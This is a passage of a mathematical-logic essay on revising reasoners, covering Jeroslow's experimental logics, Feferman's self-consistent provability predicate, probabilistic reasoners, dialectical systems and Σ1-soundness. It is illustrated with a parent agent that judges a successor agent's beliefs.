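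Godziszewski concludes that the undecidable sentences are not "algorithmically learnable", his term for limit-computable. This needs qualifying, because a guesser can decide *which* Π1 sentences PA leaves undecided by starting with yes and switching to no if it finds a proof or a refutation. However, no guesser can decide what follows from those sentences.

The complexity of a set of axioms is a poor guide to the complexity of its theorems. Another example from the same paper is the set of Π1 sentences that PA plus Con(PA) proves but PA alone does not. No program can list these sentences, since such a list would also give a list of all the Π1 sentences that PA fails to prove. Yet adding them to PA gives PA plus Con(PA), whose theorems a program can list.

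A reasoner could also count all its recurring sentences as beliefs, including those it keeps withdrawing and accepting again. Hájek proved, again with a diagonal sentence, that these beliefs still miss some simple truth if they contain PA, are closed under logic and are *2-consistent*. A theory is 2-consistent if there is no Π1 property ψ for which it proves "some number x has property ψ" while refuting ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on.

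1. Suppose that the beliefs include every true Π1 sentence. Then they include every true Σ2 sentence.
2. They include no false Σ2 sentence. If "some x has property ψ" is false, then each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ... is a false Π1 sentence, and PA refutes it. By 2-consistency, the beliefs do not include "some x has property ψ".
3. Let κ be the Σ2 sentence "from some stage on, the program never accepts this sentence". If κ is a belief, it is true by step 2, so the program eventually stops accepting it and it is not recurring. If κ is not a belief, it is not recurring, so it is true, and by step 1 it is a belief. Both cases are impossible.

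Hájek also showed that such a set of beliefs is never complete, and Salehi and Seraji strengthened this result by finding an undecided Π1 sentence.

| What counts as a belief | Possible sets of beliefs | Can they include every true Π1 sentence, if they are consistent, contain PA and are closed under logic? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable sentences of any experimental logic | Σ2 | Yes |
| Recurring sentences of any experimental logic | Π2 | Not if they are 2-consistent |
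| Theorems of a convergent logic | Δ2 | No |

Using more limits moves the omission to more complex sentences but does not remove it. With two nested limits, we can run the same completion procedure on PA plus all the true Π1 sentences, and the result is a complete, consistent theory that is right about every Π1 sentence. But Hájek generalised Jeroslow's theorem to every level by showing that a consistent theory that contains PA, is closed under logic, and is decidable with k nested limits omits some true Πk sentence. The two-limit theory therefore omits some true Π2 sentence, and the reasoner no longer has a running answer to act on.

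### Probabilities and true Π2 sentences

A reasoner that assigns probabilities need not answer yes or no, so it might avoid these results by staying partly uncertain. Let P(φ, n) be the probability that a program assigns to the sentence φ at stage n. We might hope that P(φ, n) converges for every φ as n grows, and that the limit is 1 whenever φ is a true Π1 sentence.

At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that an agent must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 statements if its probability for any true Π1 statement approaches 1 as it sees more examples, and its beliefs also satisfy "some plausible coherence properties". The first condition might seem reasonable, according to the abstract of their report, which MIRI released in 2014 as *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve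 true Π2 sentences*.

The abstract does not list the coherence properties, but the following conditions are enough for a proof:

- A program computes P(φ, n) for every sentence φ and every stage n.
- If φ is a true Π1 sentence, then P(φ, n) tends to 1.
- If PA proves that φ implies "not ψ", and P(φ, n) tends to 1, then P(ψ, n) tends to 0.

Let ε be a small positive number, such as 1/1000. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ρ equivalent to "for every m there is a stage n after m with P(ρ, n) < ε". So ρ is a Π2 sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below ε at infinitely many stages.

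Suppose ρ is false. Then for some stage m, the sentence "After stage m, the probability of ρ is always at least ε" is true. This sentence is Π1, so its probability tends to 1. PA proves that it implies "not ρ", so the probability of ρ tends to 0. This contradicts the fact that the probability of ρ stays at or above ε after stage m.

So ρ is true, and its probability falls below ε infinitely often. If the probability converges, its limit is at most ε. ρ is short because only its description of ε varies with ε, and 1/1000 takes few symbols to describe.

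We can remove ε by using the sentence "for every k, at some stage after k, this sentence's probability is below 1/k". The same argument shows that the sentence is true and that its probability comes arbitrarily close to 0. If the probability converges, its limit is 0, so the reasoner ends up giving probability 0 to a true sentence.

### Do probabilities avoid Jeroslow's theorem?

The Sawin–Demski theorem concerns Π2 truths, so it seems to allow a reasoner whose probabilities converge on every sentence, are coherent in the limit, and converge to 1 for every true Π1 sentence, as long as the reasoner misjudges some Π2 sentences. Jeroslow's theorem does not directly rule out such a reasoner either. The sentences with limiting probability 1 form a consistent theory that contains PA and is closed under logic, but a guesser may be unable to decide which sentences these are, because a probability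 converging to 1 can be hard to distinguish for a long time from one converging to 0.999.

If the probabilities converge, these sentences form a Π2 set, like the recurring sentences of an experimental logic. But Hájek's result requires 2-consistency, which coherence does not guarantee. A coherent assignment can give probability 1 to "some number has property ψ" and probability 0 to "n has property ψ" for every number n.

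The most obvious diagonal sentence, "from some stage on, this sentence has probability below 1/2", also fails to produce a contradiction. If its probability is eventually always below 1/2, some true Π1 sentence implies it, and its probability should tend to 1. If its probability is eventually always at least 1/2, some true Π1 sentence refutes it, and its probability should tend to 0. But the probability can also converge to 1/2 while crossing it infinitely often. The sentence is then false, but no true Π1 sentence refutes it, so the reasoner has made no error.

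We can close this gap with a sentence about the probability at a particular stage instead of in the limit. We derive the argument below from the definitions; it is not a published result, although it is close enough to Jeroslow's argument that someone may well have found it before.

Suppose a program computes probabilities that converge on every sentence, are coherent over PA in the limit, and tend to 1 on every true Π1 sentence. Call a probability *steady from stage s* if it stays within 1/8 of its value at s from then on. Let χ be the sentence "at the first stage from which my probability is steady, it is below 1/2".

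1. The probability of χ converges, so there is a first stage s from which it is steady. Let α be the sentence "the probability of χ is steady from stage s". This is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1.
2. For each stage before s, there is a later stage at which the probability differs by more than 1/8. There are finitely many of these facts to check, so PA proves that the probability is not steady from any stage before s. PA can also calculate the value at s.
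3. Suppose the value at s is below 1/2. Then PA proves that α implies χ. By coherence, the probability of χ must tend to 1. But it is steady from s, so it never rises above 5/8 again.
4. Suppose the value at s is 1/2 or more. Then PA proves that α implies "not χ", so the probability of χ must tend to 0. But it never falls below 3/8 again.

For example, suppose the probability of χ is 0.9 at the first stage, 0.2 at the second, and 0.45 at the third, and then stays between 0.40 and 0.45. The third stage is the first steady one, and the probability there is below 1/2, so χ is true. Anyone who accepts PA and is certain that the probability will stay in this range can deduce χ. A coherent reasoner with this certainty would have to raise the probability of χ, which would take it out of the range.

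If all these steps are right, the requirements cannot hold together, and a convergent and coherent reasoner never becomes more than 5/8 confident in α, a true Π1 sentence about the steadiness of its own probability. In step 3, α implies χ, so the limiting probability of α cannot exceed that of χ, which is at most 5/8. In step 4, the limiting probability of α cannot exceed that of "not χ", which is also at most 5/8.

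With more sentences we can lower this bound as far as we like. Let "steady" now mean "never differing by more than 1/100", and take ten sentences, of which the jth is "at the first stage from which all ten of our probabilities are steady, the jth is the lowest", with ties broken in favour of the earlier sentence. PA proves that at most one of them is true, so their limiting probabilities add up to at most 1, and the lowest limit is at most 1/10. The true sentence is the one with the lowest probability at that stage, so its limit is at most 0.12. PA can deduce it from the Π1 sentence stating that all ten probabilities are steady from that stage on, so the Π1 sentence also has a limiting probability of at most 0.12.

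If the coherence properties in the Sawin–Demski theorem include convergence on every sentence to a distribution that is coherent over PA, then no reasoner satisfies the theorem's hypotheses, and it is vacuously true. If the theorem requires convergence only on true Π1 sentences, as the paper's title suggests, then it is not vacuous, because there are reasoners that satisfy the weaker conditions in the proof above.

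One such reasoner works with the Π1 sentences that have no counterexample so far. At stage n, it searches the first n candidate proofs for the first one that proves φ or "not φ" from PA and these sentences, and gives φ probability 1 or 0 accordingly. If it finds no proof, or if the first proof has changed since the previous stage, it gives φ probability 1/2 instead. Its probability for φ tends to 1 exactly when φ follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, because only then does φ have a proof whose Π1 premises never get a counterexample.

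For this reasoner, ρ is true, as the theorem requires, and its probability is 0 infinitely often. No true premises refute ρ, so its probability does not tend to 0 and also returns to 1/2 or 1 infinitely often. The reasoner therefore "disbelieves" ρ only in the sense that it keeps returning to disbelief.

### Which requirement to give up

Without coherence, the other two requirements are easy to meet. A reasoner can treat Σ1 and Π1 sentences as the guesser does and give every other sentence probability 1/2 forever. Its probability for its own χ then stays at 1/2 from stage 0 and is never below 1/2, so χ is false. The reasoner becomes certain that this probability never changes, from which "not χ" is provable in PA, but it leaves χ at 1/2. Failing to use the Π1 truths it has learned is a serious defect in an agent that is supposed to act on its conclusions.

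A reasoner that gives up convergence and looks for the first surviving proof still gets every true Π1 sentence and everything that follows from these sentences. But its answers to some other questions never stop changing, so someone who has to act on its current answer may make infinitely many mistakes.

The remaining option is to give up accuracy on Π1 sentences, and there is an independent argument for doing so. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) discusses the principle that every sentence with a model should have non-zero probability, which it calls the strong Cournot principle.

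Because no evidence can raise a probability from zero, the principle requires a positive probability for every sentence consistent with PA. This includes a small probability for "PA is inconsistent". A reasoner that follows the principle therefore gives Con(PA), a true Π1 sentence, a probability below 1, even without a diagonal construction.

The same paper shows that the principle conflicts with the Gaifman condition, under which the probability of "every number passes" is the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all pass. Over PA, this condition would give probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, since PA proves each finite part. Applying it again for each further quantifier would give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, a set that no computation with a fixed number of limits can produce.

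Even if we don't require accuracy on Π1 sentences, convergence isn't automatic. Suppose a reasoner regards A and B as independent, each with probability 1/2, and then learns that A implies B. This rules out the case "A and not B", which had probability 1/4, so the probability of A falls to 1/3 and that of B rises to 2/3. The post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* builds on this effect. Someone who chooses which theorems to show the reasoner can lower a sentence's probability by proving that it implies many others, and raise it again by proving that many others imply it.

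A later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that nobody can manipulate in this way and that converges to a coherent distribution. The prior draws sentences at random, one after another, and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones by propositional logic. If the derivation about χ is correct, a computable reasoner of this kind, when coherent over PA, must leave some true Π1 sentences well short of certainty. Logical inductors, which also converge to coherent probabilities, have the same limitation. The parent's confidence in a water tank setting may therefore never approach 1, even if the setting is safe for ever.

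## How a revising theory can prove its own consistency

A settled, consistent theory must leave out some true Π1 sentence, but that sentence need not be the statement of its own consistency. In 1960 Solomon Feferman described a reasoner that ends up believing exactly the theorems of PA, and PA proves that this reasoner is consistent. Unlike an ordinary user of PA, Feferman's reasoner is prepared to drop axioms.

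### Feferman's reasoner

Number the axioms of PA as A1, A2, A3 and so on, and let PAₙ be the theory that has only the first n of them. Feferman's reasoner believes whatever follows from an initial list of axioms in which nobody will ever find a contradiction. We write Bel(φ) for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses this:

Bel(φ): for some n, PAₙ proves φ and PAₙ is consistent.

*Peano's Smart Children* (Visser 1989) also describes the reasoner as a program that works in stages. The program lists the proofs of PA. If it reaches a proof of 0 = 1, it finds the highest-numbered axiom in that proof and scratches out every proof that uses this axiom or a later one. It then continues listing proofs, skipping those that use the dropped axioms, and repeats the procedure whenever it reaches another proof of 0 = 1. Visser calls a proof *stable* if the program lists it and never scratches it out.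 The reasoner's beliefs are the conclusions of the stable proofs.

Here is how the program might run on some other list of axioms, one that does contain contradictions.

| Stage | What the program finds | Axioms still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | All |
| 1,000 | A proof of 0 = 1 from A2, A5 and A9 | A1 to A8 |
| 50,000 | A proof of 0 = 1 from A1, A4 and A6 | A1 to A5 |
| Later | No further contradiction | A1 to A5 |

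The program drops A10 along with A9, even if A10 is harmless. After the first contradiction it can find at most eight more, because each one shortens the list. So its verdict on each sentence eventually stops changing, and Bel is a Δ2 predicate.

When the program runs on the axioms of PA, it never scratches out a proof, because PA is consistent, so its stable beliefs are exactly the theorems of PA. Henk and Pakhomov (2016) explain in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* that Feferman's predicate is true of the same sentences as ordinary provability, yet PA proves the consistency statement only for Feferman's predicate. PA therefore cannot prove that the two predicates agree, since otherwise it would prove Con(PA).

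### What PA proves about this reasoner

The proof that the reasoner never believes 0 = 1 takes one line. Bel(0 = 1) means that some consistent PAₙ proves 0 = 1, which is impossible. The program scratches out any proof of 0 = 1 as soon as it appears, because such a proof always uses its own highest-numbered axiom.

This self-trust is more substantial because PA also proves that the reasoner's beliefs are closed under logic. Suppose the reasoner believes "φ implies ψ" because PAₘ proves it, and φ because PAₙ proves it. One of these lists contains the other, so the longer one proves ψ, and since it is consistent, the reasoner believes ψ. This is the derivability condition D2, with Bel in place of □.

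Condition D1 also holds: if PA proves φ, then PA proves Bel(φ). Any proof of φ uses only the axioms of some PAₙ, so PA can prove that PAₙ proves φ. PA must also prove that PAₙ is consistent, which it can do for each particular n. The first n axioms have limited complexity, so PA can define truth for sentences of that complexity. We can rewrite any proof from these axioms so that no line is much more complex than the axioms. PA then proves by induction that every line is true, so no line can be 0 = 1. Each n needs its own definition of truth, so the separate proofs do not combine into a single proof that every PAₙ is consistent, which would prove Con(PA).

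PA also proves "if φ, then Bel(φ)" for every Σ1 sentence φ. A fixed, short list of axioms is enough to confirm any calculation that halts, and PA proves this list consistent.

Together these facts give a reflection principle. Suppose the reasoner stably believes a Π1 sentence φ, and φ is false. Then "not φ" is a true Σ1 sentence, so the reasoner believes it too, and by D2 it believes 0 = 1. But PA proves that the reasoner does not believe 0 = 1. So PA proves "if Bel(φ), then φ" for every Π1 sentence φ, although by Löb's theorem PA proves "if □φ, then φ" only when it proves φ.

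We can apply this to the parent that wants a successor to take over the water tank. The parent can prove in PA that, for every setting, if a successor of Feferman's kind stably believes the setting is safe, then the setting is safe. The successor believes the same theorems as the parent, so it can endorse a copy of itself by the same argument, and the line of agents no longer loses strength with each generation.

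The weak point is the word "stably", because a successor that adopts a setting as soon as it finds a proof acts before anyone has established that the proof is stable. Visser describes someone who accepts PA without knowing that it is consistent. This person knows of each particular proof that it is stable, without knowing that all proofs are. Given a particular proof, we can look up its highest-numbered axiom and prove the corresponding PAₙ consistent. But the parent has to approve the successor before either of them has found the proof.

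### The derivability condition that fails

Gödel's second theorem follows from D1, D2 and D3. Bel satisfies D1 and D2, and PA proves that the reasoner is consistent, so D3 must fail. This means that for some φ, PA does not prove "if Bel(φ), then Bel(Bel(φ))". The reasoner cannot in general infer "I stably believe that I stably believe φ" from "I stably believe φ".

*Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) notes that, for ordinary provability, logicians usually derive D3 from the more general fact that PA proves that every true Σ1 sentence is provable. Since □φ is a Σ1 sentence, D3 is a special case. Feferman proved that the general fact holds for a family of predicates, and Visser (2018), in *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb*, confirms that Bel belongs to this family. But Bel(φ) includes the claim that a theory is consistent,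 so it is not in Σ1 form and the general fact does not cover it.

To see how D3 could go wrong, imagine that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot disprove. Let PAₘ be the longest consistent list, and let φ be the conjunction of its m axioms. The reasoner stably believes φ. To believe Bel(φ) as well, it would have to prove from these same m axioms that some consistent list proves φ. Any such list proves everything that PAₘ proves, so PAₘ would have proved its own consistency, and Gödel's theorem forbids that. (The imagined m has to be larger than any number we could name, because PA proves PAₙ consistent for each particular n.)

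We can also name a sentence for which PA does not prove D3. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ that PA proves equivalent to "not Bel(γ)". Suppose PA proved D3 for γ.

1. If Bel(γ), then by D1 and D2 the reasoner also believes "not Bel(γ)".
2. If Bel(γ), then by D3 the reasoner also believes Bel(γ). With step 1 and D2, it believes 0 = 1.
3. PA proves that the reasoner does not believe 0 = 1. So PA proves "not Bel(γ)", which is equivalent to γ.
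4. Since PA proves γ, by D1 it proves Bel(γ), which contradicts step 3. PA would be inconsistent.

Still, every instance of D3 is true. If the reasoner stably believes φ, then φ is a theorem of PA. By D1, Bel(φ) is then also a theorem, so the reasoner stably believes Bel(φ) too. But the reasoner has no proof in advance that this holds in all cases.

A reasoner can also have a provable consistency statement without revising anything. J. Barkley Rosser's method counts a proof of φ only if there is no shorter proof of "not φ". A program can check this as soon as it finds the proof of φ, so it never has to withdraw a conclusion, and PA proves that the method does not accept 0 = 1. According to *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (Kurahashi, 2022), such a predicate always violates D2 or D3. Some Rosser predicates satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3, depending on how they are constructed.

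However, PA cannot prove that a Rosser reasoner's conclusions are closed under all the axioms and rules of logic, a limitation that Visser traces to Feferman. If PA could prove this, it could also prove that the reasoner accepts every true Σ1 sentence. Because acceptance is final, "the reasoner accepts φ" is itself a Σ1 sentence, so D3 would follow and Gödel's theorem would apply. Revision therefore allows the same reasoner to be both provably consistent and provably closed under logic.

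### The logic of stable belief

Logicians study predicates like Bel by treating them as modal operators, like "necessarily", and asking which general principles, such as D2, PA proves for all sentences φ and ψ. Robert Solovay showed that for ordinary provability in PA, these principles form a logic called GL, whose distinctive axiom is a version of Löb's theorem. GL cannot be the logic of Bel, because it is incompatible with a provable consistency statement.

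Visser studied stable belief and ordinary provability side by side. PA proves the following principles for Feferman's reasoner, among others:

- If PA is consistent, then Bel(φ) holds exactly when □φ does.
- If □φ, then Bel(□φ).
- If Bel(φ), then □Bel(φ).

The last principle comes close to D3. If the reasoner stably believes φ, then PA proves that it stably believes φ. But the reasoner stably believes this only if the proof comes from a consistent list of axioms, and PA cannot show in general that the proof comes from such a list.

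Visser also considers a reasoner that discards less. It goes through the theorems of PA in the order of their proofs and keeps each one that is consistent with those it has already kept, so one contradiction no longer makes it discard all the later axioms. For this variant, PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the reasoner believes either φ or "not φ" for every φ. This is because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so the reasoner eventually considers each one. Visser gives axioms for the variant and proves them complete for a certain class of finite models, but has only a partial result on carrying these models over into arithmetic.

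For Feferman's own reasoner, Volodya Shavrukov found the exact logic in *A smart child of Peano's* (1994). Shavrukov's version uses the fragments IΣₙ, which restrict PA's induction to Σₙ properties, instead of the first n axioms. Apart from D1 and D2, the logic of Bel has just two axioms:

- Not Bel(0 = 1).
- If Bel(φ), then Bel("either Bel(φ), or if Bel(ψ), then ψ").

The longer axiom is a weakened form of D3. A reasoner that believes φ cannot conclude that it believes Bel(φ), but it does believe that either Bel(φ) holds or, if it believes ψ, ψ is true. Roughly, this is because the reasoner will withdraw φ only if the fragment it now relies on is inconsistent, in which case it will fall back on a weaker one. The present fragment proves that the conclusions of the weaker ones are true, at least for simple enough sentences. So either the reasoner keeps φ, or the beliefs that replace its present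 ones are correct.

Besides the principles that PA proves, *A smart child of Peano's* lists two that are true of the reasoner but that PA does not prove in general: "if Bel(φ), then φ" and D3.

A theory that gives up D3 may still be unable to prove its own consistency. Kurahashi reports that for every consistent theory T that contains PA and has a sufficiently simple list of axioms, there is a Σ2 predicate that is true of exactly T's theorems and whose logic is K. This logic has only D1 and D2, and T proves neither D3 nor the consistency statement for the predicate. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) uses this predicate to correct the common belief that Gödel's second theorem holds exactly when all three conditions do.

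For each n ≥ 2, Kurahashi has also found a Σ2 predicate that obeys a weakened version of Löb's theorem, in which a reasoner that believes "if Bel(...Bel(φ)...), then φ", with n nested occurrences of Bel, also believes φ. T does not prove the consistency statement for any of these predicates either. If it did, it would also prove that the reasoner never has an n-fold nested belief in 0 = 1, and by the weakened theorem the reasoner would then believe 0 = 1.

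Other principles are unprovable whatever the predicate. Richard Montague proved that no provability predicate provably satisfies "if Bel(φ), then φ" for every φ. Kurahashi adds that, if T does not prove Bel(0 = 1), no predicate that satisfies D2 provably obeys "if not Bel(φ), then Bel(not Bel(φ))", so such a reasoner cannot prove in general that it recognises what it does not believe.

### A complete theory that proves its own consistency

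Feferman's reasoner believes only what PA proves, whereas Jeroslow's self-consistent theory of 1975 goes beyond PA. Chao and Seraji generalise Jeroslow's example. In the simplest case of their construction, we complete PA as before, adding each sentence if it is consistent with what we already have and its negation otherwise, but we put Con(PA) first on the list. We call the resulting theory C.

1. PA does not refute Con(PA), so the first step adds Con(PA), and C contains it.
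2. Now reason in PA plus Con(PA). We start from a consistent theory. If a theory is consistent, then it stays consistent when we add φ or when we add "not φ", because if both additions led to contradictions, the theory would refute both φ and "not φ". By induction, the theory is consistent after every step.
3. A contradiction in C would use only finitely many sentences, so it would already appear after some step. Therefore C is consistent.
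4. Steps 2 and 3 are a proof of Con(C) from PA plus Con(PA). C contains both, so C proves Con(C).

PA plus Con(PA) does not prove its own consistency, even though C, which has infinitely many further axioms, does. The consistency of PA plus Con(PA) is a stronger claim than Con(PA), because PA plus Con(PA) cannot prove that the extra axiom introduces no contradiction. The consistency of C, however, follows from the consistency of PA alone, because the rule admits a sentence only if it introduces no contradiction.

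Like every complete, consistent, limit-computable extension of PA, C contains a false Σ1 sentence. It also contains a false sentence about its own members. Membership in C is definable in arithmetic, so there is a sentence μ that PA proves equivalent to "μ is not in C". Since C is complete, it contains either μ or its negation, and whichever it contains is false.

- **C contains μ.** Then C proves that μ is not in C, which is false.
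- **C contains "not μ".** Then C proves that μ is in C. This is false as well, because C is consistent. And since C proves its own consistency, it also proves that "not μ" is not in C.

Either way, C contains a sentence that C proves is not in C. So C fails D1, the condition that lets a reasoner recognise each of its own beliefs. Feferman's reasoner satisfies D1, since PA proves "I stably believe φ" for every φ the reasoner stably believes. C's self-trust is less convincing than that of Feferman's reasoner because C incorrectly describes the theory it proves consistent, although that theory is in fact consistent.

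### Dialectical systems

Both constructions propose axioms, look for contradictions, and drop whatever causes one. In the 1970s Roberto Magari introduced *dialectical systems* as a general model of this procedure. As San Mauro, Amidei and colleagues, in *Trial and error mathematics*, describe it, a dialectical system has three ingredients:

- a number c that stands for a contradiction;
- a deduction operator H, which determines what follows from a finite set of statements;
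- a proposing function f, which puts forward statements for the system to accept or reject as provisional theses.

The statements the system eventually accepts form a *dialectical set*. We obtain C by letting c stand for 0 = 1, H be deduction from PA together with the given statements, and f list all sentences, starting with Con(PA). San Mauro and colleagues also study two extensions, p-dialectical and q-dialectical systems, which add a revision mechanism. They aim to model how a mathematician chooses the axioms of a new theory by trial and error.

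All three kinds of system produce only Δ2 sets, so a guesser can decide what they eventually accept. For dialectical sets, the number of mind changes always has a computable bound, as it did for the completion procedure. Sets from the two extensions need not have such a bound, and they occur at every level of the Ershov hierarchy.

The added freedom produces more sets but does not increase computational power. For each of the three kinds, every set is exactly as hard to compute as some set that an ordinary program can list, and every degree of difficulty found among listable sets occurs.

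If H obeys the rules of classical logic and does not derive c from the empty set of premises, the accepted statements always form a completion of some theory. A system that starts from PA therefore cannot leave difficult sentences undecided, so it ends up with false Σ1 sentences among its theses, whichever of the three mechanisms it uses. The mechanism does affect which completions the system can reach. San Mauro and colleagues show that dialectical and q-dialectical systems have the same completions, whereas PA has a p-dialectical completion that neither of the other two kinds of system can produce.

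Whether such a system proves its own consistency depends on the order in which f proposes sentences. If f proposes the negation of Con(PA) first, the resulting theory is as consistent as C, but it proves that PA is inconsistent and therefore that it is inconsistent itself.

### Is the consistency only a matter of description?

One can object that PA proves Feferman's reasoner consistent only because of how we described it. The one-line proof doesn't depend on what the axioms are, so PA proves the corresponding statement for any list of axioms, even one that begins with 0 = 1. The proof therefore gives someone who doubts PA no reason to doubt it less.

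The objection gains support from the fact that the same theorems can be described in several ways. Henk and Pakhomov study *slow provability*, which uses the fragment IΣₙ only if an extremely fast-growing function has a value at n. The function has a value everywhere, so slow provability has the same theorems as PA, but PA cannot prove this. Adding the slow consistency statement to PA gives a theory strictly stronger than PA and strictly weaker than PA plus Con(PA). The same set of theorems therefore has three consistency statements of different strengths, and PA proves the weakest but not the slow one or Con(PA). Feferman distinguished a formula that picks out the right axioms from one that also expresses what it is to be an axiom of PA. The formula inside Bel only picks out the right axioms.

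A designer can build the program that scratches out proofs, and Bel accurately describes what that program believes in the end. The objection would be decisive if we instead offered Bel as a definition of provability in PA. Visser thinks it philosophically best to treat the whole apparatus for generating theorems as part of a system's identity. On this view, Feferman's program and an ordinary proof-lister for PA are two different systems that happen to agree. Feferman's program is consistent by design, much as a fuse makes a circuit safe regardless of which appliances are plugged in, and a parent that has to judge a successor from its code needs facts about design.

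The reply is good, but it also shows how little the consistency statement covers. "The program never drops an axiom of PA" is equivalent to Con(PA), so the parent cannot prove it. If PA were inconsistent, the successor would remain consistent by dropping some of PA's axioms. The parent can prove that its successor's settled beliefs will be consistent, but not that they will include every theorem of PA.

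According to a well-known argument, the human mind cannot be a machine, because we can know that we are consistent, but a consistent machine that lists its theorems cannot prove that it is. Martin Kaså reconstructed Jeroslow's example in 2012, and his *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (2017) evaluates what theories of this kind contribute to the debate about mechanism and knowable self-consistency. These theories block at least the quick version of the argument, because a program that revises its theorems is still a machine.

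It is harder to settle whether such a machine *knows* that it is consistent, and the two constructions differ on this point. The consistency of Feferman's reasoner has a short proof in PA, and PA also proves that this proof is stable. If proof from PA gives knowledge at all, the reasoner knows that it is consistent.

C's proof of its own consistency starts from Con(PA), but the program that approximates C can never indicate that Con(PA) is permanent. If PA plus Con(PA) were inconsistent, the program would have to replace Con(PA) with its negation, and C would then prove its own inconsistency. So to know that C proves itself consistent, we must already know that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent. We could then establish C's consistency without C's proof, because it follows from Con(PA) alone.

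## Why a revising theory still cannot prove its own soundness

PA proves that a settled belief of Feferman's reasoner is true if the belief is a Π1 sentence, such as "the tank never overflows". A parent may also want to rely on a successor's belief that a button gets pressed on some day. This is a Σ1 sentence, and PA does not prove that every settled Σ1 belief is true.

Let φ be the Σ1 sentence "PA is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proved "if Bel(φ), then φ". If PA is consistent, then φ is false, so the reasoner does not believe φ. The reasoner's beliefs are then the theorems of PA, so PA does not prove φ either, which means that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent. PA plus Con(PA) would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So PA cannot rule out that the reasoner settles on a false belief that some search succeeds.

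No stably enumerable theory that contains PA and is Σ1-sound proves its own Σ1-soundness, however it is designed. More exactly, let T be such a theory, and let σ(x) be any Σ2 formula that is true of exactly the axioms of T. Then T does not prove "every Σ1 sentence that follows from the sentences satisfying σ is true". Feferman made a consistency statement provable by choosing an unusual σ, but no choice of σ makes the statement of Σ1-soundness provable.

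### From one button to every request

The theorem is easier to prove for Π2 sentences. We can switch to them because a theory containing PA is Σ1-sound exactly when it is Π2-sound.

Π2-soundness implies Σ1-soundness because every Σ1 sentence is also a Π2 sentence with an unused first quantifier. For the converse, suppose that a theory proves "the program answers every request", but the program never answers request 17. Then the theory also proves "the program answers request 17", which is a false Σ1 sentence. More generally, every false Π2 sentence has a false Σ1 instance that follows from it by logic alone. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves that the two soundness statements are equivalent.

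Kikuchi and Kurahashi (2017), in *Generalizations of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for Σn-Definable Theories of Arithmetic*, list the known fact that Σn-soundness is equivalent to Πn+1-soundness. With n = 0, this is the equivalence between consistency and Π1-soundness. With n = 1, it means that a parent needs no stronger principle to rely on a successor that promises to answer every request (a Π2 sentence) than to rely on one that promises to press a button (a Σ1 sentence).

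### The proof

In *On Some Generalizations of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026) give a short proof that they credit to a referee of a paper by Henry Towsner and James Walsh. Let T and σ be as above, let R be the sentence "every Π2 sentence that follows from the axioms of T is true", and suppose that T proves R. In R and in the steps below, "x is an axiom of T" stands for σ(x).

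1. The proof of R uses only finitely many axioms of T. Let φ1, ..., φn be these axioms, together with enough others to derive IΣ1, a fragment of PA that a finite number of axioms can express and to which Gödel's second theorem already applies.
2. Add the n sentences "φ1 is an axiom of T", ..., "φn is an axiom of T", which are true Σ2 sentences. Call the resulting finite theory F.
3. F is consistent. If it were not, T would prove that at least one of the n added sentences is false. This would be a false Π2 sentence, and T is Π2-sound.
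4. Now reason in F, and suppose that F is inconsistent. Then φ1, ..., φn prove that at least one of them is not an axiom of T. They are all axioms of T, so T proves this too. It is a Π2 sentence, so by R it is true. But F contains the statements that all of them are axioms of T, which is a contradiction.
5. Step 4 is a proof in F that F is consistent. Since F is finite and consistent and contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's second theorem says there is no such proof. So T does not prove R.

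Even if no program can list T, the proof needs only a finite part of it. T may fail to prove that particular sentences are among its axioms, but step 2 supplies this information.

The proof also explains why a revising theory can prove its own consistency. If T proves only its own consistency, it has reflection for Π1 sentences, but step 4 needs reflection for the sentence "at least one of φ1, ..., φn is not an axiom of T", which is Π2 when σ is Σ2. With the usual description of PA, a program can check whether a sentence is an axiom, so the sentence in step 4 is simple enough for Π1 reflection, and the argument gives Gödel's original theorem.

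### Earlier versions of the theorem

Jeroslow's 1975 paper on experimental logics already contains a result of this kind (Theorem 6). In Chao and Seraji's restatement, a limit-computable extension of PA cannot prove its own Σ2-soundness if it is Σ1-sound and meets some further technical conditions. This result is weaker than the theorem above, because a theory that cannot prove its Σ2-soundness might still prove its Σ1-soundness.

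In 2016 Chao and Seraji proved the theorem for Σ1-soundness and for any Σ2 set of axioms, along with its analogues at higher levels. They first assumed that PA can prove the theory includes all of PA's axioms, then removed this assumption. Removing it matters for Feferman's reasoner, because PA cannot prove that the reasoner keeps all of PA's axioms. Kikuchi and Kurahashi found the theorem independently.

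A parent also cannot solve the problem by giving its successor a very weak theory, at least if a program can list that theory. Chao and Seraji show that a computably listed, Σ1-sound theory with a symbol for exponentiation cannot prove its own Σ1-soundness, even if it lacks most of the basic rules of arithmetic.

A second limit helps, but only by one level. Let U be the theory whose axioms are those of PA and all true Π1 sentences. Chao and Seraji complete U by the procedure that produced the self-consistent complete theory C, putting Con(U) first on the list. The resulting theory, C′, proves its own consistency. Since C′ contains all true Π1 sentences, it also proves that it is consistent with them, which amounts to proving its own Σ1-soundness. C′ is in fact Σ1-sound. But deciding what it contains takes two nested limits, and like every complete theory at this level, it contains a false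 Σ2 sentence.

C proves that it is not Σ1-sound. The argument that a complete, consistent, limit-computable extension of PA must contain a false Σ1 sentence can be carried out in PA plus Con(PA), and C contains both. An agent that believed C would know that it was wrong about whether some program halts, but could not identify which one.

### Savelyev's version

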